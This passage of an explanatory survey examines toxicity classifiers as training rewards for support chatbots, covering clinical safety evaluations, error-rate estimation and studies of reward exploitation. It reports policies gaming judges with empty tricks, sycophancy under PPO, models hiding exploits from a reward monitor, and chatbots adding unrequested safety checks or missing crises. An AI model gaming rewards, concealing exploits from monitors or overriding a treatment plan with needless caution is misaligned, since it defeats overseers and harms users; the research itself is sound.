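One such change would do no harm, and the second question may even be the better one. Counsellors don't have to repeat every insult, and none of these studies tested whether doing so helps. The concern is that, over thousands of conversations, a model could learn to avoid repeating people's words when they swear, insult themselves or report what an abuser called them, while still repeating the words of people who say they feel low. The effect could resemble one that Xu and colleagues found, in which detoxified models changed the subject more often when prompts were in African-American English.

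No published training experiment seems to have measured this in support conversations. A developer could test it by giving the trained and untrained models the same disclosures in mild and in strong language, then counting how often each model's replies refer to what the person said. If the trained model avoids the disclosures in strong language, the developer could mask words taken from the user's message before scoring the reply. This would prevent a false alarm on the peer's question, but the classifier would also miss a reply that agreed with the insult.

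## What clinical evaluations show: harmful replies in polite language

Suppose someone tells a chatbot that they have given away their dog, paid off their debts and finally feel calm. A clinician would recognise that the person may be preparing for suicide. The reply "I'm so glad you feel calmer! It's wonderful to have everything in order" would suit someone who had just moved house, but here it could be fatal. A toxicity classifier whose only input is the reply must give it the same score in both cases.

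### Harm without rude words

That reply is harmful because the chatbot didn't ask about suicide. A classifier that scores only the reply's wording can't detect a missing question. Showing it the person's message would help only if its training had included examples of messages that call for such a question, and Jigsaw's raters never labelled comments for that.

A toxicity reward may even favour the omission. Asking "Are you thinking about killing yourself?" is the safer reply, but it contains a violent word. If the classifier scored the question at 0.30 and the cheerful reply at 0.01, the ideal policy would shift the odds towards the cheerful reply by a factor of about 4, given the same reward and drift penalty as in the example of the grieving person. These scores are guesses, but classifiers tend to give higher scores to text containing such words.

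Other harmful replies are courteous but wrong, such as the advice about tablets and wine. A chatbot can also agree with a delusion, for instance by telling someone who believes the neighbours are poisoning the tap water that it is wise to stop drinking it. Or it can praise the self-discipline of someone who plans to eat only every third day.

Clinical test sets focus on situations like these. For *Evaluating the Clinical Safety of LLMs* (2025), four licensed therapists wrote messages that would legally oblige an American therapist to stop and consider reporting or intervening. The messages covered threats to oneself or others, domestic abuse, psychotic symptoms, inappropriate behaviour towards children and neglect of dependent adults. *Between Help and Harm* (2025) collected more than 2,000 user messages and sorted them using six categories of mental-health crisis. It rates chatbots' replies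 from 1 (harmful) to 5 (fully appropriate), so a polite reply that ignores the danger can get the lowest score.

Some clinical researchers use "toxic" in a much broader sense than Jigsaw does. *MHSafeEval* (2026) grades toxic language by a chatbot acting as a counsellor. Level 1 includes mildly inappropriate wording, level 3 includes openly degrading language, and level 4 includes "professionally framed toxic language" that makes a person's harmful view of themselves feel authoritative and fixed. "People with your history rarely sustain close relationships" might qualify as level 4. A polite sentence can therefore rank as more serious than an insult on this scale, although a classifier trained on web comments would almost certainly score the insult as more toxic.

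### Misplaced cheerfulness

Cheerful replies can also do harm by dismissing a person's feelings. *Incongruent Positivity* (Almajed and ALdayel, 2025) compares human and machine replies to 745 Reddit posts. It treats 379 posts from forums on grief and stress as severe concerns, and 366 from forums on relationships and general advice as mild ones. For each post, it compares the highest-ranked human reply with one generated by Llama 3.2 1B, a very small language model.

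Annotators looked for three faults. A dismissive reply implies that the person is overreacting, a minimising one plays down the problem with generic advice, and an unrealistic one offers impractical optimism. One minimising reply to a burned-out student was "Everyone goes through this. Try drinking more water and walking daily."

For severe concerns, the annotators found 15.4% of the model's replies dismissive and 33.0% minimising, compared with 7.0% and 26.8% of the human replies. For mild concerns, however, they found 56.8% of the human replies minimising, compared with 19.4% of the model's.

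The gap in dismissive replies is too large to be due to the choice of posts alone, but the labels are not very reliable. Cohen's kappa for annotator agreement on misplaced positivity was 0.88 for mild concerns but only 0.31 for severe ones. Using the highest-ranked human replies also favours the humans, and larger models may do better than Llama 3.2 1B.

The annotators also judged which reply in each pair gave more emotional relief. They preferred the model's reply in 65.8% of the mild cases but the human's in 50.1% of the severe ones, where many pairs were ties or offered no relief. A developer who tested such a model only on mild cases could get a misleadingly good result.

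Adding an empathy term to the reward may not solve this. Almajed and ALdayel fine-tuned two larger models on peer replies that showed either strong or weak emotional reactions. The models trained on strong reactions produced more minimising language, reaching 62.1% of replies in one setting. This result is tentative because the labels came from a classifier whose macro F1 on human-labelled replies was only 0.52.

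### TherapyGym: a reward built from clinical criteria

A developer can instead reward a model for doing what clinicians consider good therapy. In *TherapyGym*, Huang, Chbeir and colleagues (2026) did this for cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT), which helps people examine and change the thoughts and habits that sustain their distress. The researchers, mostly at Stanford, needed an automatic judge for the training, so they first collected expert ratings to test one against.

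Several language models played the therapist in conversations with a simulated patient. Two licensed CBT practitioners, both co-authors, then rated 116 dialogues with five turns on each side. They used the Cognitive Therapy Rating Scale, a standard form for assessing human therapists, which scores 11 skills from 0 to 6. The skills include setting an agenda, understanding the patient and assigning homework. The February 2026 preprint reports 1,270 expert ratings, and a revised version reports 993.

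The practitioners also marked whether the therapist had committed any of four safety violations:

- giving a medical opinion or advice on medication
- failing to address a crisis or imminent risk
- failing to address abuse
- failing to address functional impairment, meaning serious difficulty with daily life

Three of the four are omissions. None of the labels covers rudeness, although a therapist who seems hostile or demeaning gets the lowest score on the scale's interpersonal effectiveness item.

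The judge, TherapyJudge, is a general-purpose language model that reads the whole dialogue with the scoring criteria. The researchers used Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet as the judge for training. Its skill scores had an average rank correlation of 0.56 with the practitioners' scores. The practitioners agreed only moderately with each other, with an average alpha of 0.52 on the fifth of the dialogues that were rated twice. The researchers left the two skills with the weakest agreement out of the reward.

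The reward for a dialogue is the sum of the nine remaining skill scores minus a penalty for each violation:

R = (s₁ + s₂ + … + s₉) − λ × (number of violations)

Each s is a skill score divided by 6, so it lies between 0 and 1. In the revised version, Huang and colleagues set λ to 0.1. Taken literally, this is a very small penalty. Missing a suicidal crisis subtracts 0.1, while raising a single skill by one point on the 0–6 scale adds 0.17, so a slightly better homework assignment could outweigh a missed crisis.

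The actual penalty may have been larger than the formula implies. The caption to the published training curves describes the reward as a weighted average, and the axis stops at 0.7, although a sum of nine scores could reach 9. If the training averaged the skills and still subtracted 0.1 per violation, one missed crisis would cancel 5.4 points on a single skill, nearly the whole scale. Anyone who copies the formula needs to know whether the training used a sum or an average.

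The researchers used GRPO to train Qwen3-4B, a small open model. The model played the therapist in four dialogues for each of 13,093 patient profiles. Each dialogue received one reward, which applied to everything the model said in it. Missing a crisis therefore made all of the model's sentences in that dialogue a little less likely, including the good ones.

### What the training changed

The practitioners then rated 20 dialogues from before training and 20 from after it, without knowing which were which. In the February preprint, average skill rose from 0.10 to 0.60 on the 0–1 scale. In the revised version, it rose slightly less, from 0.15 to 0.57. The average violation rate fell from 0.38 to 0.20 in both versions. The table gives the share of dialogues with each violation. Its last column comes from a second training run without the safety penalty.

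| Violation | Experts, before | Experts, after | Judge, before | Judge, after | Judge, no penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed crisis | 50% | 20% | 60% | 10% | 70% |
| Missed functional impairment | 80% | 40% | 80% | 30% | 70% |
| Missed abuse | 20% | 20% | 10% | 10% | 30% |
| Medical advice | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Average | 38% | 20% | 38% | 13% | 43% |

With 20 dialogues per group, the experts' rates mean that about 10 dialogues missed a crisis before training and 4 did after it, a difference that chance could explain. The fall from 16 to 8 dialogues for functional impairment is harder to attribute to chance. Failures to address abuse didn't decrease, which can't be seen from the average.

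The run without a penalty is the strongest evidence here that a model can be polite without being safe. Rewarding empathy and technique raised the model's average skill score from 0.16 before training to 0.53. It scored 0.87 for understanding, which covers listening and empathy, compared with 0.77 for the run with the penalty. But the training did not make it safer, and the judge found that it missed a crisis in 70% of dialogues.

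The untrained model was polite too. When one simulated patient wondered whether keeping everything at a distance was making them lonelier, it said that feeling lonely was understandable and that healing couldn't be rushed. The trained model suggested a small experiment for the week, such as sitting with a particular person for five minutes without talking. Both replies are kind, so toxicity scores would give no reason to prefer the second.

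Several checks suggest that the gain in skill is real. An outside clinician rated ten dialogues from before training and ten from after it, without knowing which were which, and the average rose from 0.19 to 0.69. Two language models not used in the reward also preferred the trained version. Adding CBT jargon to 320 sessions didn't raise the judge's scores, so the policy couldn't have earned its reward through vocabulary alone. But these checks didn't measure safety, and every patient in the training and the expert comparison was simulated.

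### What 99% accuracy means for rare violations

The February preprint reports that the judge's safety labels matched the experts' 99% of the time. Like the accuracy figures for toxicity classifiers on web comments, this number means little without the base rate of violations. The 116 dialogues have four labels each, or 464 in total. If the experts had found only five violations, a judge that never flagged anything would be right 98.9% of the time.

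The revised version reports no medical-advice violations among 97 labelled dialogues, so a judge that always answered "no" would be perfectly accurate on this category. The test therefore can't show whether the judge would notice a chatbot recommending a dangerous dose.

The revision drops the 99% figure. For labels with enough violations to measure, it reports an average recall of 0.90 and an average F1 of 0.55. On a single label, those values would imply a precision of about 0.40, so roughly six in ten flags would be wrong. Accuracy could then reach 99% only if about one dialogue in 150 contained a violation, which would be less than one dialogue in the whole collection. The revised figures are more useful because they reflect how the judge handles actual violations.

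A judge with high recall and low precision may be acceptable for screening dialogues for human review. When used as a reward, the same judge also penalises many safe dialogues, though GRPO still gets a useful signal if the judge flags unsafe dialogues more often than safe ones.

In the table, the experts and the judge each found about 30 violations in 80 decisions before training. After training, the experts found 16 and the judge only 10, so a developer who relied only on the judge would have overestimated the improvement. The gap could have appeared because the policy had started to learn what the judge overlooks, a form of over-optimisation that is also a risk with toxicity rewards, but a difference of six decisions is too small to establish this.

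There is better evidence that the judge can recognise poor therapy by human counsellors. Huang and colleagues applied it to 133 real sessions that others had already rated as high or low quality. Its skill scores separated the two groups with an AUC of 0.93, and it flagged medical advice in 48% of the low-quality sessions and 7% of the high-quality ones. The sessions had no expert safety labels, so this result doesn't show how many of the flags were correct.

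### When a reassuring reply disrupts treatment

Some treatments require a therapist to withhold reassurance, even though reassurance is usually a safe choice for a chatbot. In prolonged exposure, a treatment for post-traumatic stress, the patient recounts the traumatic memory in detail and stays with the distress until it becomes bearable. A therapist who interrupts to calm the patient can reinforce the avoidance that the treatment is meant to reduce.

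*AI Safety Training Can be Clinically Harmful* (Suhas BN, Sherrill and colleagues, 2026) tested four language models on 250 moments from synthetic exposure therapy sessions. Three other language models judged each reply on criteria that included acknowledgment (whether the reply recognised the patient's distress) and therapeutic appropriateness (whether it resembled what a therapist following the treatment would say).

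Average acknowledgment was between 0.91 and 1.00 for all four models. Appropriateness was lower and fell as the scenarios became more severe:

| Model | Routine (12 scenarios) | Distress (57) | Near crisis (175) | Imminent risk (6) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.72 |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.61 | 0.33 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.62 | 0.33 |
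| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.48 | 0.22 |

The last column has the most striking scores but is the least reliable. It covers six scenarios with three judges each, so 0.33 means 6 favourable judgments out of 18. The paper is also inconsistent, because one of its later tables gives Sonnet 0.33 for imminent risk instead of 0.72. The fall from distress to near crisis is better supported because it is based on many more scenarios.

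In one example, a patient relived a car crash, frozen in front of oncoming traffic. The reference reply only asked them to rate their distress, which kept them in the memory. Gemini told the patient to notice their feet on the floor, said they were safe, and mentioned emergency services. In another, a patient recalled a hostage situation, and Gemini told them to follow the instructions of the authorities on the scene, as if the event were happening now. The judges flagged 49 replies in which Gemini treated a memory as a present emergency.

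Suhas BN and colleagues repeated the test with 146 CBT exercises in which the model challenges an unhelpful thought and proposes a more balanced one. All four models did well, with overall scores from 0.93 to 0.96. They then added a sentence about thoughts of self-harm to 29 of the exercises. GPT-OSS completed 71% of these, compared with 92% of the original exercises. Sonnet usually finished the task but often added a safety check, and its score for avoiding unnecessary safety language fell from 0.99 to 0.61. Qwen's and Gemini's results hardly changed.

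Whether Sonnet's check was a fault is debatable, because one set of clinical criteria can forbid a reply that another requires. The instructions told the models to mention crisis services only if the client was in imminent danger, and the evaluation counted the check as interference. In TherapyGym, however, a therapist who hears about thoughts of self-harm and continues the exercise could be marked for failing to address a crisis.

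### What the study shows about safety training

Suhas BN and colleagues attribute these failures to safety training, in which developers use human feedback to make models helpful and cautious. This is plausible because the replies resemble what a general chatbot should say to a stranger in danger. But the study didn't compare any model before and after safety training, so it can't separate the effect of that training from the effects of model size, other training or a poor grasp of exposure therapy.

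The differences between models also complicate the explanation. Sonnet did best in the exposure scenarios, but its performance fell more than Qwen's and Gemini's when self-harm entered the CBT exercises. The paper describes the same ranking of models in both therapies, but its results don't support this. Safety training may cause particular habits in particular models, but the study doesn't show that it generally makes models worse at therapy.

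No clinicians checked the replies, and the judges often disagreed. Claude Opus 4.6 gave an average appropriateness score of 0.52, while GPT-5.4 gave 0.90. In 396 cases, Opus rejected a reply that GPT-5.4 approved. The researchers found that Opus usually took the exposure treatment into account, while GPT-5.4 tended to judge the replies as ordinary supportive conversation.

The study provides even less direct evidence about toxicity rewards. The researchers didn't train any model with one or run a toxicity classifier on the replies. They say the calming replies would do well on standard safety benchmarks, including for toxicity. This is very likely true, but they didn't test it.

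A toxicity reward could make the problem worse. In the hostage example, the reference reply was "How does the gunman react?", whereas a typical calming reply mentions breathing and safety. If a classifier gave the question even a slightly higher toxicity score because of the word "gunman", GRPO could consistently reward the model for interrupting the patient. Scoring the study's published examples with Perspective or Detoxify would be a quick first test.

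### A harm classifier for dental advice

If toxicity classifiers learned the wrong concept, an obvious remedy is to train a classifier on harm itself. *A cross-sectional evaluation of Large Language Model answers to dental questions* (Mysior, Mysior and colleagues, 2026) shows how well this can work when professionals supply the labels. The researchers put 30 questions to six language models in Polish and English, and two dentists labelled each of the 2,700 answers as harmful or harmless.

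The definition of harm covered dangerous home treatments, wrong doses and failure to refer a patient urgently when a delay could be life-threatening. Failure to refer is an omission, which toxicity labels do not cover. The dentists agreed substantially on which answers were harmful, with a kappa of 0.72, and an answer counted as harmful if either dentist judged it so.

The classifier's input included the question as well as the answer, which provided context that Perspective and Detoxify usually lack. The researchers trained it on 1,680 answers and tested it on 420 answers to questions that weren't in the training data. It produced 122 false positives and 28 false negatives, so its accuracy was only 64%. If a third of the test answers were harmful, it would have flagged 112 of the 140 harmful answers, but more than half of its 234 flags would have been wrong.

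The test was demanding, but dividing the data by question left only six questions for it, so a few difficult ones could have lowered the result considerably. On answers from a model that hadn't contributed any training data, the classifier's agreement with the dentists (kappa) was about 0.5 in English and 0.35 in Polish.

Mysior and colleagues prefer false alarms to missed harm because a person can review a flagged answer. No one reviews the flags when the classifier is used as a reward, so a model penalised for every flag could learn to avoid the harmless but specific advice that the classifier often flags. A similar problem appeared when the researchers gave the answering models a safety prompt. The share of questions with at least one harmful answer fell from 56% to 30% for three of the models, but more answers became too brief to help a patient. The researchers had written the prompt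 with these questions in mind, so the improvement may be smaller elsewhere.

Training a classifier on the kind of harm it needs to detect is still worthwhile. In *LifeTox*, a model trained on unethical advice did far better than Perspective. But the dental study shows that professional labels and a suitable definition of harm don't guarantee an accurate classifier, especially for questions missing from the training data.

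### The case for keeping a toxicity term

A toxicity score can still be useful in a support chatbot, because classifiers react strongly to open abuse and swearing, which clinical criteria may hardly cover. *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile* (2026) reproduces a text written by a language model in which a character swears repeatedly and talks of murder. Detoxify scored it 0.9956. The same paper found that Detoxify gives a wide range of toxic texts nearly identical scores close to 1, which is enough to flag them.

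Such an alarm could help in TherapyGym, where hostility isn't one of the four safety violations and directly affects only one of the nine skills in the reward. A therapist who insulted the patient once in an otherwise skilful session might lose very little reward. A separate penalty for very high toxicity scores would cover that gap. Most polite replies would score too low to trigger it, so it would rarely interfere with the clinical parts of the reward.

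The amount of computation also matters. TherapyGym's training ran for 280 steps, with 16 patients per step and four dialogues per patient, so a large commercial model had to process 17,920 full dialogues. Detoxify is much smaller and can score every reply as the chatbot generates it.

Clinical judges also make mistakes, sometimes many. *Blending Human and LLM Expertise to Detect Hallucinations and Omissions* (2026) tested language models as judges of a mental-health chatbot's replies and found an F1 of only 0.169. Combining language models with clinically chosen features raised the score to 0.717 for invented claims and 0.637 for omissions. Individual human annotators scored 0.536. An automatic system can therefore detect some omissions if its designers specify what a good reply should contain, but even people find the task difficult.

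These errors are a reason to use more than one signal, but they don't justify replacing clinical judgment with a toxicity score. A judge that detects half of all missed crises is unreliable, but it still provides information that a rudeness score doesn't. A toxicity term is most useful as a check that takes little compute and catches a narrow kind of failure, alongside other terms that address crises, facts and treatment.

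### Scoring the same replies for both

No published study seems to have run a toxicity classifier on chatbot replies that clinicians had also judged for safety. Such a study would show how many dangerous replies get low toxicity scores and how many good ones get high scores.

A rubric from CounselBench, a benchmark for mental-health advice, comes closest. As reproduced in *CARE-MH* (2026), it asks a rater to score a reply's toxicity from 1 to 5, say whether it contains medical advice that only a licensed professional should give, and rate whether its statements are correct. A courteous reply with a dangerous error could therefore get the best score for toxicity and the worst for accuracy. But the toxicity score comes from a rater who sees the user's post, so it doesn't show how Perspective or Detoxify would score the same reply.

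The 116 TherapyGym dialogues already have expert safety labels, so a researcher could easily run Detoxify on the therapists' turns and calculate the toxicity score's AUC for each violation. An AUC near 0.5 would mean that the score does no better than chance at detecting that violation. An AUC well below 0.5 would mean that the safer dialogues tend to get higher toxicity scores, perhaps because their therapists mentioned suicide or abuse by name.

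## How a toxicity reward is checked in a new setting

Before rewarding a bereavement chatbot for low toxicity scores, a developer can test how often those scores would be wrong about its replies. The developer first defines the harm the scores should detect, then has qualified people label a sample of text from the new setting. The developer uses these labels to estimate how often the classifier flags harmless text and how often it misses harmful text. They repeat the test during training and finally evaluate the model with a measure that was not used in the reward.

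### Stating the harm

"Unsafe" is too vague to label, but a pharmacist could apply a definition such as "tells someone that a dangerous combination of drugs is safe". That definition also makes it clear that a toxicity score is the wrong tool. Hartmann and colleagues want the makers of any successor to Perspective to state what it measures, under what conditions, and where that stops applying. A developer who specifies the same things for a reward will sometimes find that no toxicity score covers the harm, and then doesn't need to check one any further.

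If the harm is abuse by the chatbot, a toxicity score may fit, but the developer still has to choose which one. Perspective and Detoxify both give a score for severe toxicity as well as one for toxicity. According to the definition that Chen and colleagues reproduce, Perspective's severe toxicity score is much less sensitive to "positive uses of curse words". Among their 3,081 peer replies from Reddit, 294 scored above 0.5 for toxicity, but fewer than 20 did so for severe toxicity. Penalising only severe toxicity might spare the condolence with the swear word, though the study doesn't show whether the few replies with high severe toxicity scores were the abusive ones.

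### Drawing the sample

The sample should consist of the untrained policy's replies to messages from the new setting, since this is the text the reward will score. Each reply should be kept with the conversation before it. A random sample shows how common the harm is, but it may contain hardly any flagged replies. If a classifier flags 1% of replies, 500 random ones will include about five. Developers can instead sample flagged and unflagged replies separately, then correct for the different sampling rates.

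The sample also needs enough long replies and enough difficult conversations, such as those with swearing, suicidal thoughts, medication or accounts of abuse. In Chen and colleagues' data, the flagged replies that showed empathy were longer than the other flagged replies (an average of 58 tokens compared with 35), and Perspective marked a smaller share of their text as toxic (51% compared with 70%). A sample of short replies would contain too few that mix empathy with text marked as toxic.

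### Choosing the labellers

Who is qualified to label replies depends on the harm. A pharmacist can judge doses, but missed crises should be judged by clinicians, like the two practitioners who rated TherapyGym's dialogues. Labellers should see the user's message but not the classifier's score. At least two of them should label some of the same replies, so that the developer can see how far they agree. Hartmann and colleagues would keep labellers' disagreements in the data, because an average doesn't show whether everyone was unsure or two groups held opposite views.

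A language model can help check the labels. For Hartmann and colleagues' survey of research on Perspective, the first author read excerpts from 397 papers and recorded whether and how each one used the service. GPT-5-mini, an OpenAI model, labelled the same excerpts. Its labels matched the author's in 97.2% of cases on whether a paper used Perspective, and in 80.3% on the type of use. The author reconsidered every disagreement and changed three of the type labels, although people who recheck their own work may be inclined to confirm it.

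### Estimating both error rates

A developer who samples flagged and unflagged replies at different rates has to correct for the difference, as a hand check by Chen and colleagues shows. They checked 50 of the 532 replies that Perspective or OpenAI's moderation service had flagged, and 50 of the 2,549 that neither had flagged. They found 12 false positives in the first group and 1 false negative in the second, so the services classified 87 of the 100 replies correctly. However, each flagged reply in the sample represents about 11 in the dataset (532 / 50), and each unflagged one represents about 51 (2,549 / 50), so the two groups' results have to be weighted accordingly to estimate accuracy on the whole dataset.

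| Replies | Sample: toxic | Sample: acceptable | Dataset: toxic | Dataset: acceptable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 38 | 12 | 404 | 128 |
| Unflagged | 1 | 49 | 51 | 2,498 |

The last two columns are estimates, and they give quite different results from the raw sample:

| Measure | Raw sample | Weighted | Weighted calculation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 87% | 94% | (404 + 2,498) / 3,081 |
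| Precision | 76% | 76% | 404 / 532 |
| Recall | 97% | 89% | 404 / (404 + 51) |
| False-positive rate | 20% | 5% | 128 / (128 + 2,498) |

Precision stays the same because it depends only on flagged replies. Recall and the false-positive rate are both too high in the raw sample because it includes too few unflagged replies.

The weighted recall is still very uncertain, since it depends on a single missed reply. With no missed replies in the 50, the estimate would have been 100%. With two it would have been 80%, and with three 73%. A 95% confidence interval for one miss in 50 runs from about 0.05% to 10.6%, which means between 1 and 270 missed replies in the dataset. Recall could therefore be anywhere from 60% to nearly 100%, even without any uncertainty about precision. (Precision has its own interval, from about 62% to 87%.)

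If labellers read 500 unflagged replies instead of 50 and found ten toxic ones, the estimated recall would still be 89%, but the interval would shrink to between 81% and 94%. Rarer harms require larger samples. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than one in 1,000 unflagged replies is dangerous, labellers would have to read about 3,000 of them and find no dangerous ones.

Dangerous advice in polite language may score close to zero, so a developer who saves work by reading mostly replies that score just below the threshold can miss it. This approach finds rude replies that the classifier nearly caught. To find dangerous advice, the developer should read more replies about medication or suicide, whatever their scores, and then weight the results in the same way.

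The 89% figure is also for two services combined, under a definition of harm that included profanity, so it isn't Perspective's recall for unsafe replies. A developer with a narrower definition would need new labels, and the same calculation could then give a much lower figure.

Error rates at a threshold are enough to check a filter, but GRPO trains a model on comparisons between replies to the same prompt. A developer can test these comparisons by asking labellers which of two replies is worse and counting how often the reward scores that reply higher. The two replies to the grieving person would count as an error in this test, even if both toxicity scores were correct.

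### Predicting which errors a policy will exploit

*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026), a mathematical analysis of reinforcement learning, proves that reward errors have a negligible effect on training when they occur on text the policy rarely writes. It also shows that the policy can become more likely to write replies with mediocre rewards, which can hold up training for a long time. Scoring such a reply too low can therefore speed up learning by steering the policy away from it. Because the effect of an error depends on which replies are misjudged, two toxicity classifiers with the same error rates could produce quite different chatbots.

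Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, tested whether a developer can predict the first exploited error before training. Their judges were language models that compare an answer to a maths problem with the correct one. Some judges accept empty tricks, such as a lone "{" or the words "Thought process:". For each of 14 tricks, the researchers calculated its "exposure", the number of undeserved rewards to expect in each training step:

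exposure = replies per step × share of replies that use the trick × share of those that the judge accepts

With 256 replies per step, a trick that appears in 4% of them and fools the judge 60% of the time has an exposure of about 6, meaning that it fools the judge in about 6 replies per step.

The researchers trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model using GRPO, in 36 main runs with seven judges. The policy learned to exploit a trick in 12 runs, and the first trick it exploited was always the one with the highest exposure. The trick that the judge accepted most often came first in only six of those runs. A judge's overall accuracy was a poor guide to risk. Policies exploited a judge with 97.9% accuracy in all three runs on hard problems, but one with 93.3% accuracy in only one of three, because the more accurate judge accepted the tricks more often.

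Exploitation happened only on hard problems, where few honest answers earn a reward and each accepted trick therefore has a large advantage. A refined version of exposure takes this into account:

p × (a − q) / √(q(1 − q))

Here p is the share of replies that use the trick, a is how often the judge accepts those replies, and q is how often the judge accepts the starting policy's replies in general.

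The formula suggests that a pass-or-fail toxicity reward would be most vulnerable when users swear or describe violence, because the policy would then gain most from changing the subject. These are also the conversations where changing the subject might hurt people most. Suppose a bland change of subject passes the classifier 99% of the time. When users write mildly and 98% of all replies pass, the formula gives 0.07p. When users swear or describe violence, the policy may repeat their words, and perhaps only 40% of its replies pass. The formula then gives 1.20p, about 17 times as much.

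That extrapolates from maths to conversation. In the experiment, the tricks were so rare in the original model's answers (19 of 174,760) that the researchers had to add examples to its fine-tuning data. Without those examples, they saw no exploitation in 300 steps. Exposure also predicts only which trick is exploited first. In several runs, the first trick was later replaced by one that the judge accepted more often. A version for toxicity would need a list of suspect habits, such as stock sympathy or changing the subject, and a developer can't calculate the exposure of a habit that isn't on the list.

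Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026), in *SimHack*, predict when exploitation will become dominant, meaning that at least half of a model's answers exploit a loophole. They fitted a simulator to ten training runs of a small coding model, then used it to predict the outcome for eight training set-ups of a larger one. Their predictions of the median step at which exploitation became dominant were off by 11.3% on average. Estimates from five real runs of the same set-up were off by 23.5%, because the outcome varies a lot by chance. They also found that exploitation doesn't always become dominant sooner in a model that exploits a loophole more often at the start. This is compatible with Lyu and colleagues' result, because Lyu and colleagues compared tricks within the same training set-up, while Deng and colleagues varied the order of the tasks, the learning rate and other settings.

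A developer may also want to preview a whole reward, for example to choose the weight of a toxicity term. Hamidieh, Daras and Torralba (2026), in *PoEM*, combine models that have already learned from separate rewards. If the new reward is a weighted sum of the old ones, the ideal policy multiplies the changes that each old reward made to a reply's probability, raising each change to the power of its weight. Suppose training for empathy makes the condolence with the swear word twice as likely, and training for low toxicity makes it a tenth as likely. With equal weights of 1, the combined factor is 2 × 0.1 = 0.2. Halving the toxicity weight gives 2 × √0.1, or about 0.63. (A final adjustment makes all the probabilities add up to 1.)

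The preview is exact only for ideally trained models. Hamidieh and colleagues therefore calculate a coverage score to estimate how well the existing models can represent a new reward. They tested the method on rewards for properties such as readability and on reward models for qualities such as helpfulness and harmlessness, mostly with small language models.

Nobody appears to have tried any of these prediction methods on a Jigsaw-trained toxicity classifier. Exposure would be the easiest to try because it only requires sampling replies from the policy and scoring them.

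### Testing again during training

A classifier's error rates change as the policy changes. When toxic replies become rarer, a larger share of the remaining high scores will be wrong. Welbl and colleagues found this with their filtered models. The developer therefore needs labels for the policy's new replies, because the original sample came from the model before training.

Lyu and colleagues' monitoring is a useful template. Every ten steps, they collected 200 answers and used a separate checker, hidden from the policy, to count wrong answers that the judge had accepted. They recorded exploitation when the share of such answers had risen by at least five percentage points in two consecutive checks. A support chatbot has no automatic checker for good care, so clinicians might read replies at four or five points during the run. A five-point rise would be far too late a warning for dangerous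 advice, so it is better to give every version of the model the same set of risky messages and look at each failure.

The developer shouldn't add the results of this check to the reward. Deng and colleagues cite research by Baker and colleagues (2025) in which models learned to hide their exploits when a monitor's verdict affected the reward.

In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) add a detector to the reward after training it against an opponent. One model, the "Hacker", searches for replies that earn undeserved rewards while evading a second model, the "Auditor". The Auditor learns to recognise such replies from the reward model's internal activations. In the main training run, the reward shrinks whenever the Auditor flags a likely exploit. With Llama 3.1 8B, ordinary PPO produced sycophantic answers, which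 agree with a user's wrong opinion, 67.6% of the time. The new method reduced this to 36.4%, with almost no loss of helpfulness (78.6 compared with 79.2).

Beigi and colleagues tested the Auditor on sycophancy, excessive length and cheating on programming tasks, but not on toxicity. The Auditor needs access to the reward model's activations, so it could work with Detoxify or an open guard model but not with a closed service such as Perspective. Once the Auditor's verdicts affect the reward, they are no longer independent evidence about the finished model.

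### Grading without circularity

Hartmann and colleagues argue that toxicity research has often ignored this need for independence. Of the 241 papers they surveyed, 83 tested Perspective itself, 61 used it to evaluate language models, 50 used it to study online discussions, 29 used it to filter training data, and 18 were critiques. Researchers used Perspective's scores to label datasets such as RealToxicityPrompts, trained models on those labels, and graded the models with Perspective. Developers also filtered training data with Perspective, which was later used to grade the resulting models.

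When a classifier grades a collection it has already filtered, the grade misses the classifier's own errors. Suppose a collection has 100 toxic and 900 harmless documents, and the classifier catches 90% of the toxic ones and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. Filtering removes 90 toxic and 45 harmless documents. If the same classifier then grades the remaining 865, it flags none of them, so the collection looks clean. Human readers would still find ten toxic documents. If someone had kept the discarded text, they could also discover that many of the 45 harmless documents were by gay people writing about themselves.

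The survey measures how common each use is, but not how much circular grading has distorted published results. It puts each paper in only one category, so it can't be used to count the papers that both filtered and graded with Perspective. Hartmann and colleagues acknowledge that their argument for a self-reinforcing loop is qualitative.

They propose never using the same tool both to label training data and to grade the models built from it. They also want the tool to be independent of any company, so that no single organisation controls the definition of toxicity. For new evaluations, they recommend human labels where possible, or calibrated open classifiers reported alongside them.

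Grading the trained model with a different classifier isn't always enough. Perspective and Detoxify probably share many errors, so a model trained to score well on one is likely to score well on the other. A classifier trained on different labels is a better check, and qualified readers are better still. The developer can mix replies from before and after training with the reward, then ask the readers to judge them without knowing which are which.

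### When the classifier changes

Scores can also fall without any change in the text. In *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023) took RealToxicityPrompts, originally scored before September 2020, and rescored it with the version of Perspective available in February 2023. They report that the number of toxic prompts (those scoring above 0.5) fell by 49%, although their published counts of 21,744 and 11,676 imply a drop of 46%. About 10,000 prompts went from toxic to non-toxic, and 232 went the other way.

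After an update to Perspective, the average score of the prompts fell by 34%. In Hugging Face's detoxification recipe, training lowered the average toxicity of GPT-Neo 125M by 29%. The two figures come from different classifiers, but they show that a classifier update can lower scores as much as a successful training run. A developer who scored a model before and after the update could mistake the change in Perspective for an improvement in the model.

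Updates also changed comparisons between models. HELM, a benchmark from Stanford, ranked 37 language models on toxicity, using Perspective scores collected when each model was added. Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the same outputs in April 2023, when the benchmark was about six months old. The share of toxic outputs changed for 13 models, which moved 24 of the 37 in the ranking. OpenAI's text-curie-001 rose from 35th place to 23rd when its share fell from 10.7% to 9.0%.

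One recommendation is to rescore all the text in a comparison at the same time and publish that text with the scoring date. Benchmarks should also keep a control set of fixed texts and rescore it whenever a new model joins. The same precaution works during training. If the scores of 200 fixed replies shift between two checks, the classifier must have changed. Jigsaw announced some updates to Perspective but warned that it couldn't announce all of them.

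### Replacing Perspective

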